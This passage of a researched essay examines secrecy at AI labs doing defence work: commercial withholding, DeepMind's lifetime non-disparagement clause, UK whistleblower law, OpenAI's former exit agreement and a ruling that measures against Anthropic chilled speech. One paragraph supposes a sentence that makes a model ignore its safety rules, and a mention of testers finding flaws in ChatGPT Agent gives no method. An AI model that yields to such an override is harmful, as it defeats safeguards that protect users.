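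Labs have published some results from work with government agencies. Anthropic reported the accuracy of the nuclear classifier it built with the NNSA, though outsiders have to take the figure partly on trust because much of the knowledge needed to repeat the test is secret. OpenAI described how government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Both disclosures were about protecting products the public uses, not military systems, and in both cases the company had good news to report, a working classifier or a quick repair.

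### Commercial secrecy came first

OpenAI was already withholding important technical information before it allowed military work. Its GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, the hardware and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. The company's ban on "military and warfare" stayed in place for another ten months. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, six weeks before the Anduril announcement, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish.

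These examples show that OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy before it had a large defence business, though they do not show how much less it published over time. If a rival can copy a training method from a paper within weeks, a lab could lose its lead by publishing, whether its customers are military or civilian.

Google DeepMind also tries to keep new ideas away from rivals through non-compete agreements, which stop some departing staff from joining a competitor for a time. According to TechSpot, Google told Business Insider that the agreements were in line with market standards and that it used them "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". One former employee complained that a year's wait was "forever in AI". Some staff considered moving to places such as California, where employers cannot enforce these agreements. The agreements do not forbid anyone to publish, and they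 would make sense for a lab with no military customers.

Defence work could still add to this secrecy. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes a model ignore its safety rules. A lab would normally fix the public product and then describe the problem so that others could learn from it. But if the military ran the same model on a closed network, officials might need months to test the fixed version. Publishing in the meantime could help an enemy, so the lab would have a good reason to wait. No public example exists of a lab delaying a paper for this reason, and such a delay could be temporary.

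A lab that cites national security to withhold research might also be protecting a commercial advantage. If it had already stopped publishing that kind of research before it had a military customer, the contract is a poor explanation. Counting papers would be less useful than checking this timing, because a lab could publish just as many while leaving out the methods its rivals most wanted.

Anthropic has also moved in the opposite direction, toward giving outsiders more information. In February 2026, while it still held its Pentagon contracts, it promised to publish regular risk reports on its models, though it weakened its pledge to pause at the same time.

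### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's British staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. These non-disparagement clauses go further than an ordinary duty of confidentiality, which stops an engineer from revealing information such as an unpublished test result. They can also stop her from calling a military contract reckless, even if she relies only on newspaper reports.

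In 2024, Andreas Kirsch signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he raised it in September 2026 in a formal protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing covered by British whistleblowing law. He said that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work.

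Sofia Liguori, who had just resigned over the same issue, told the BBC on 21 October, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." Kirsch posted the text of his clause the same day. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures.

Current employees in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a state that controls speech. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two employees on condition of anonymity. One told the newspaper that the public often learns about AI's harms only from the people who work on it, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

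Google first responded internally on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new staff, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

New recruits may therefore criticise Google after they leave, but not while they work there. Existing contracts have not changed, so current employees who signed the old terms have only the executive's assurance that they can speak freely after leaving. That assurance might help them in court, but it is less secure than an amended contract because a later executive might try to withdraw it. Staff asked Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, but Google's statement did not say whether it would.

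Raising concerns through Google's internal channels might correct a problem, but it does not inform the public. Kirsch had already made a formal disclosure about the clause, but the company announced changes only after he and Liguori spoke publicly.

Google's clause covers criticism of any product or decision, so there is no reason to think it was aimed at military work. It still matters for that work, because much of the organised opposition to Google's Pentagon contract is at DeepMind in London. If those opponents had all obeyed the clause, the public would have had to rely much more on Google's own short description of the deal. Kirsch openly criticised the contract in April, while still an employee, so the clause did not silence everyone, but people who did obey it would be much harder to identify.

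### What whistleblower law protects

British law overrides part of the clause. Section 43J, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The rule also covers settlements in which a worker agrees to drop a legal claim. The words "in so far as" leave the rest of the term in place, so Google's clause could be void when an engineer reports a crime but still apply when she calls the company's strategy foolish.

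The *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996) requires a worker making a qualifying disclosure to reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment or a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these.

Suppose an engineer has test results showing that a model meant for air defence crews often mistakes passenger aircraft for drones. The results suggest a danger to life, so the clause probably could not stop her from making a protected disclosure. If she instead says Google should not work for any army, she is giving a moral opinion about a lawful business, and the Act probably would not protect her. Many statements about military AI fall between these examples. A warning that Google has too little oversight of the Pentagon could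 count as a warning about safety, but a tribunal might want specific information about what could go wrong.

The Act also sets stricter conditions for going to a newspaper than for reporting a problem to an employer. A worker who goes to the press usually has to show, among other things, that she had already reported the problem or reasonably feared punishment for doing so.

The Act also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. If the engineer's test results were classified and leaking them broke secrecy law, section 43J would not protect her. Classification can therefore remove whistleblower protection in the cases where a failure might be most dangerous.

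*Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, pointed out that no court has tested DeepMind's clause. The article also reported guidance from Acas, Britain's public advisory service on employment disputes, that employers may not use confidentiality agreements to prevent legally protected whistleblowing.

The uncertainty could itself keep people quiet. An engineer might think there was only a 2 per cent chance that Google would sue her, but if defending the case would cost £100,000 and she had little to gain personally by speaking, she might reasonably decide not to take the risk. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may have used standard wording without thinking much about it, but staff would have the same reason to worry.

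Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 will void agreements that stop workers from making allegations about harassment or discrimination. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), that rule will take effect sometime in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. An engineer worried about a targeting system would still have to rely on the older whistleblowing rules.

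### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until 2024, OpenAI placed harsher limits on what departing employees could say. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that their exit agreement banned them for life from criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

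At least one person, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. He said publicly that he had lost trust in the company's leaders. His complaint was about whether they would handle much more capable AI responsibly, not about the military.

OpenAI's legal position may have been weak. A commenter on *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the original employment contract reportedly required departing staff only to sign a "general release". That term normally means giving up legal claims, so a lifetime ban on criticism would have come as a surprise. The commenter argued that courts generally do not enforce surprise terms, or new terms that give the other side nothing in return, but had seen only press reports, not the contracts. Even if the argument was right, few employees would want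 to risk a fortune to test it.

OpenAI withdrew the terms after Piper exposed them in May 2024. Google has left its clause in existing contracts, although there is no report that it threatened to take back anyone's shares. Both companies changed their practice only after somebody made the wording public.

OpenAI dropped its exit agreement about six months before it announced the Anduril partnership, so fear of losing equity under that agreement is a poor explanation for the lack of known resignations over the partnership. Former staff might have stayed quiet for other reasons, including ordinary confidentiality duties or concern about their next job.

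In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of uncontrolled AI development, arguing that AI companies' financial interests could hinder proper oversight. Their concern about openness predates both Google's classified agreement and OpenAI's deal with Anduril.

### Did punishing Anthropic silence others?

Judge Rita Lin found that the government's campaign against Anthropic had discouraged open discussion. In her March 2026 order blocking the measures, she noted warnings from many outside groups that the government's actions also hurt the public, partly by "chilling" debate about AI safety. In American law, chilling speech means making people afraid to speak without formally banning it.

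Lin's evidence included briefs from people and organisations that were not parties to the case. In a passage of her order quoted in *sbaumohl's Shortform*, she cited a brief from 37 people working on AI, who said the measures would "chill professional debate on the benefits and risks of frontier AI systems". They were well placed to judge their colleagues' mood, but they had taken Anthropic's side and were themselves speaking publicly. Their brief is better evidence of fear in the industry than of how many people stayed silent.

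In a case about retaliation for speech, a court asks whether the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, which doesn't require counting the people who stayed silent. The measures against Anthropic went far beyond its Pentagon contracts, so another executive would have reason to hesitate before criticising the Pentagon, even though Amodei kept talking.

By August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had made the point more firmly, stating in the undisputed facts section of her final ruling that the measures "Have Chilled Speech". A court can treat a fact as undisputed because the other side offered no good evidence against it, so her statement does not mean that anyone had measured the effect.

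The measures could discourage labs from reporting safety problems publicly. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that Anthropic had shown subversive tendencies by "questioning" how the military used its technology and by "raising concerns". Amodei had based some of those concerns on the company's training and testing of Claude. If another lab found that its model made dangerous mistakes in a military setting, and thought officials might treat a public warning as a sign of disloyalty, it would have a reason to tell them privately or say nothing.

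General debate about AI safety continued. Hundreds of Google employees signed the April letter against classified work two months after the government punished Anthropic. IBTimes UK reported that in September 2026 Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call to slow AI development. Any chilling effect may therefore have been strongest on criticism of the Pentagon by companies that wanted its business. Google's decision not to file a brief for Anthropic fits that pattern, but the company may have had other reasons.

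Lin's conclusion about retaliation is also in dispute. In September, the appeals court in Washington decided that the contract disagreement, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused the designation under the other statute. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported at the time of Lin's August ruling that the government was expected to fight it. A company deciding whether to criticise the Pentagon would have to consider both rulings and what it could lose while waiting for a higher court to choose between them.
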